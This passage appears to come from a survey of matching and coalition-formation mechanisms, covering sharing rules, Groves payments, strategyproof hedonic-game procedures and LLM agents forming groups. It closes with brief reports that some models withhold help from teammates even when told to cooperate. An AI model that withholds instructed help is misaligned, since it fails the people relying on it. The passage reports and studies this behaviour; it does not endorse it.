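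If agents each have at least two attributes, and these interact richly enough, the only division that works regardless of which side of the market is larger gives employers the same percentage of every match's value, apart from a possible constant amount. A fixed percentage works because the matchmaker can also pay each agent their own percentage of every other pair's value, which makes the agent's payoff a fixed fraction of the total.

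An example shows why percentages that vary between coalitions fail. A researcher can join a software firm, where coding skill a produces 100a, or a publisher, where writing skill b produces 100b. The choice affects nobody else's output. The researcher keeps 60% of what they produce at the firm and 40% at the publisher. The matchmaker can add a bonus for joining the publisher, but its size cannot depend on the researcher's own report.

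If both skills are 1, the two jobs are equally valuable, and the bonus has to be 20 to make the researcher indifferent between them. If both skills are 2, it has to be 40, so no single bonus works in both cases. With a bonus of 20, a researcher with a coding skill of 2 and a writing skill of 2.2 gets 120 at the firm and 108 at the publisher. This researcher has a reason to understate their writing skill, even though they would produce 20 more at the publisher.

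The rule is less strict when a single number describes each agent and better partners add more to each other's work. Any division then allows efficient matching if better partners also add more to each other's shares.

Dizdar and Moldovanu suggest that their theorem may explain uniform sharing rules in practice. German law gives university researchers 30% of the profit from their inventions, whatever the circumstances, while inventors at other public employers can negotiate. Sharecropping contracts in many countries split the harvest roughly in half.

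Unlike these fixed percentages, the tailored shares that made the four workers' optimum stable vary from pair to pair, with worker 2 getting 62% of the pair 1-2 and 38% of the pair 2-3. Tailored shares keep people from leaving when the designer knows every value. When the designer doesn't, fixed percentages with added payments lead people to report their values truthfully, but people may still want to leave.

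For example, workers 1 and 3 could be on one side of a market and workers 2 and 4 on the other, with every pair splitting its value equally. The pair 1-4 counts as worth 0, since the model has no negative values. Groves payments add half of the other pair's 500 to each worker's own 250, so the workers get 2,000 in total but produce only 1,000. Dizdar and Moldovanu note that the payments cannot always balance when everyone has private information, but that a variant always leaves a surplus. In this variant, agents pay for what their presence costs others on their own side.

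Worker 1 pays 150 because, without worker 1, worker 3 could get 400 with worker 2 instead of 250 with worker 4. Worker 4 pays 150 for the corresponding reason, and workers 2 and 3 pay nothing. The matchmaker keeps 300. But workers 2 and 3 would still gain by pairing up, so the matchmaker needs the power to enforce the matching.

Claudio Mezzetti showed that efficient matching is possible under any division, not only fixed percentages, if people are paid after the results are known. Dizdar and Moldovanu consider this unrealistic for their setting because money would have to flow between pairs according to what each pair had produced, and partners could manipulate the results together.

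### Honest reports without payments

An organiser who forms student project groups usually can't pay anyone, but can instead use a strategyproof procedure, in which no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Flammini, Kodric and colleagues (2021) calculate how far the sum of payoffs under such procedures can fall short of the highest possible sum when agents report their values for each other. Their measure, the approximation ratio, is the highest possible sum divided by the sum the procedure achieves, in the worst case, so 1 is best. They consider only procedures that never produce a negative sum.

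| Possible values for another agent | Additively separable games | Fractional games |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from −1 to 1 | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | n/2 |
| −1, 0 or 1 | Between n − 2 and the order of n² | Between 2 and the order of n |
| −1, 0 or 1, with random choices | Between 2 and the order of n | Between 1.5 and 8 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | Between 1.2 and 2 |

If nobody dislikes anybody in an additively separable game, the organiser can achieve a ratio of 1 by putting everyone in one group and ignoring the reports. In fractional games, the same procedure can lose a factor of n/2, but no deterministic strategyproof procedure does better.

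An example with three agents shows why the ratio is unbounded in general. Suppose agent 3 values agent 2 at 0.9, agent 2 values agent 3 at −0.01, agent 1 values agent 2 at 0.01, and all other values are 0. Putting all three together gives the highest sum, 0.9. But if agent 2 claims to value agent 3 at −1, the only partition with a positive reported sum is {1,2}, {3}. Any procedure with a bounded ratio must choose it, so agent 2 avoids a loss of 0.01 by lying. To remove this incentive, the procedure has to separate agents 2 and 3 even when agent 2 is honest, which reduces the sum from 0.9 to 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers makes the ratio arbitrarily large, and letting the procedure choose randomly doesn't prevent this.

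Restricting reports to "like", "neutral" and "dislike" limits the loss, but one popular agent can still make it large. Suppose 18 fans like a star who is indifferent to them and likes only a friend. The friend dislikes the fans and is neutral about the star. The best partition puts the star with the fans, for a sum of 18. But if the star claims to dislike the fans, the only partition with a positive reported sum pairs the star with the friend. A strategyproof procedure with a bounded ratio must therefore put the star and the friend together even when the star is honest, and the sum is then 1.

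Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, get much better results from a weaker requirement. They assume that an agent considers only the best and worst possible outcomes of each report, and lies only if that improves one of the two. If values can be any numbers, every procedure that maximizes the sum of payoffs gives such an agent no reason to lie. They also give fast procedures with this property, with ratios of 2 for fractional games and n for additively separable games, which is about the best that the hardness results mentioned earlier allow. However, an agent that can guess the others' reports may still gain by lying.

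Wright and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Team Formation*, measured the trade-off in simulations. Nobody has a negative value for anyone, but teams have a fixed size, so one large group is not an option. They compared four procedures with maximizing the reported sum:

- In random serial dictatorship, agents take turns in random order, and each picks a whole team from those who are left.
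- In the Harvard Business School draft, captains take turns picking one member at a time.
- In the one-player-one-pick draft, agents who are still free when their turn comes choose a team and, if it has room, also pick its next member.
- In the market procedure, agents have nearly equal budgets and buy teammates at calculated prices.

The table covers 20 agents in teams of five, with little agreement about who is desirable. Payoffs are scaled so that having all 19 others as teammates would be worth 1. An agent has limited envy if it would stop preferring any other team once that team lost one member.

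| Procedure | Average largest gain found from lying | Average payoff if all are honest | Agents with limited envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 0, as it is strategyproof | 0.25 | 59% |
| Harvard Business School draft | 0.04 | 0.25 | 61% |
| One-player-one-pick draft | 0.10 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Market procedure | 0.29 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Maximizing the reported sum | 0.29 | 0.35 | – |

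Random teams would give an average of 4/19, or 0.21, so the strategyproof procedure captures less than a third of the possible improvement. Maximizing the reported sum would capture all of it, but only if agents told the truth despite large gains from lying. The market procedure is strategyproof in the limit of an infinitely large market, but this evidently implies little about its behavior with 20 agents. The measured gains from lying are all lower bounds, since Wright and Vorobeychik tried only 25 lies per agent in each run.

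### Language models that choose their own groups

Even an agent with no reason to lie may not know what it wants. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let language models sort themselves into groups to answer questions, and model this as a hedonic game. Every agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group of k agents has the value

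v(S) = (average of the group's best score in each skill) − 0.15 × k^1.3,

where the second term is the cost of coordination. Members split the value equally.

Equal splitting can leave such a game without a Nash stable partition, as with the producer of 10 and its follower. Guo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "potential alignment", meaning that every move that benefits the mover also raises total value. Total value is then a potential, though not an exact one, so the moves must stop.

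They report that their six agents meet this condition, but their published scores contradict it. If agent 5 leaves agent 6 to join agent 1, who is alone, agent 5's payoff rises from 0.157 to 0.182 while total value falls by 0.01.

A bigger problem is that agents never gain by cooperating in this game. In the paper's worked example with three agents, each gets between 0.30 and 0.34 alone. A member of the pair {1,2} gets only 0.10, and a member of the trio gets 0.02. In the main experiment, the formula gives each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.20 in a pair and less in any larger group. The only Nash stable partition therefore leaves all six agents alone. That partition is also the optimum, with a total of 3.29, which makes this about the easiest case a designer could face.

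The experiment consisted of 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. In each episode, agents could change groups one at a time until none wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed. Two agents ran on each of three models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These were 2024 versions, which newer models had long surpassed when the study appeared. Three of the methods differed in their prompts. Standard prompting asked for a preference directly, and chain-of-thought prompting asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper's own "Coalition-of-Thought" prompt told agents to compare skills, look for complementary strengths, estimate each group's performance and coordination costs, and then choose.

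| Method | Episodes counted as Nash stable | Same preference when asked again | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 58% |
| Greedy choice of the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Chain-of-thought | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

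Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, not by calculating their payoffs, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time counts as stable. In an episode they present as a success, agent 1 gives up a payoff of 0.57 on its own to join agents 2 and 3, where the formula gives it 0.04. The stability figures therefore don't show that agents reached the partition that is stable under the formula. With Coalition-of-Thought, the six agents ended up in 2.8 groups on average, so at most 36% of the episodes can have ended with everyone alone.

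Random error does not explain such choices well. Guo and colleagues model their agents' errors with the same kind of formula as log-linear learning, and estimate a noise level of 0.15 for GPT-4. At that level, an agent would choose 0.57 alone over 0.18 in a pair about 93% of the time. The prompt left the agents to estimate values and costs themselves, so they were acting on their own idea of a good team.

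The paper's "welfare" is the accuracy of the groups' answers, which is not total value either. Accuracy and stability don't always rise together. Greedy choice was more stable than the standard prompt but less accurate. Groups of only Claude agents were stable in 81.2% of episodes and 74% accurate, while mixed groups were stable in 73.2% of episodes and 81% accurate.

The study is more informative about consistency. Across the five methods that recorded preferences, the stability rate rose almost linearly with how often agents repeated their answers. Under Coalition-of-Thought, raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its replies more random, cut the stability rate from 73.2% to 41.5%. The rate also fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than good judgement, but the two were almost perfectly correlated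 in their data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same rates, 73.2% and 58.4%, but for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. Identical figures for different games are not convincing evidence of replication.

### Newer tests

The closest newer experiment, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino's *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), concerns pairs instead of larger groups. Language models acted for people in job markets, school admissions and the allocation of nursery places. Central procedures generally led to more stable and more efficient matchings than free negotiation, and the models were honest much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. But top trading cycles, a strategyproof procedure, did not always get more honest reports than a procedure that is not strategyproof. A proof that participants cannot gain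 by lying is therefore an imperfect guide to whether language models will be honest.

Other tests suggest that a payoff rule that works with one model may fail with another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly when competing or coordinating, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. *CoopEval* finds that recent models consistently choose their own gain in one-shot dilemmas, as designers of payoff rules assume.

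Group size also matters. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests whether copies of one model can coordinate without communicating. In most two-player games, several models did better than the equilibrium predicts. In team games with three possible actions, most models did worse.

A designer can avoid relying on the agents' choices by letting a central program pick the team. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) simulates a program that keeps adding the agent with the highest marginal contribution until the next one would cost more than it adds. The program achieved 99.5% of the best possible value with an average of two out of eight agents, but as little as 66% when values were not submodular or its estimates were noisy. This approach therefore still depends on knowing what coalitions are worth.

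Payoffs can also matter when instructions seem sufficient. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests eight leading models in tasks where they can help a teammate without any loss to themselves and are told to cooperate. Some models still withheld help, and small rewards for sharing made them cooperate. Others failed because they couldn't carry out the task well, and explicit protocols roughly doubled their performance.
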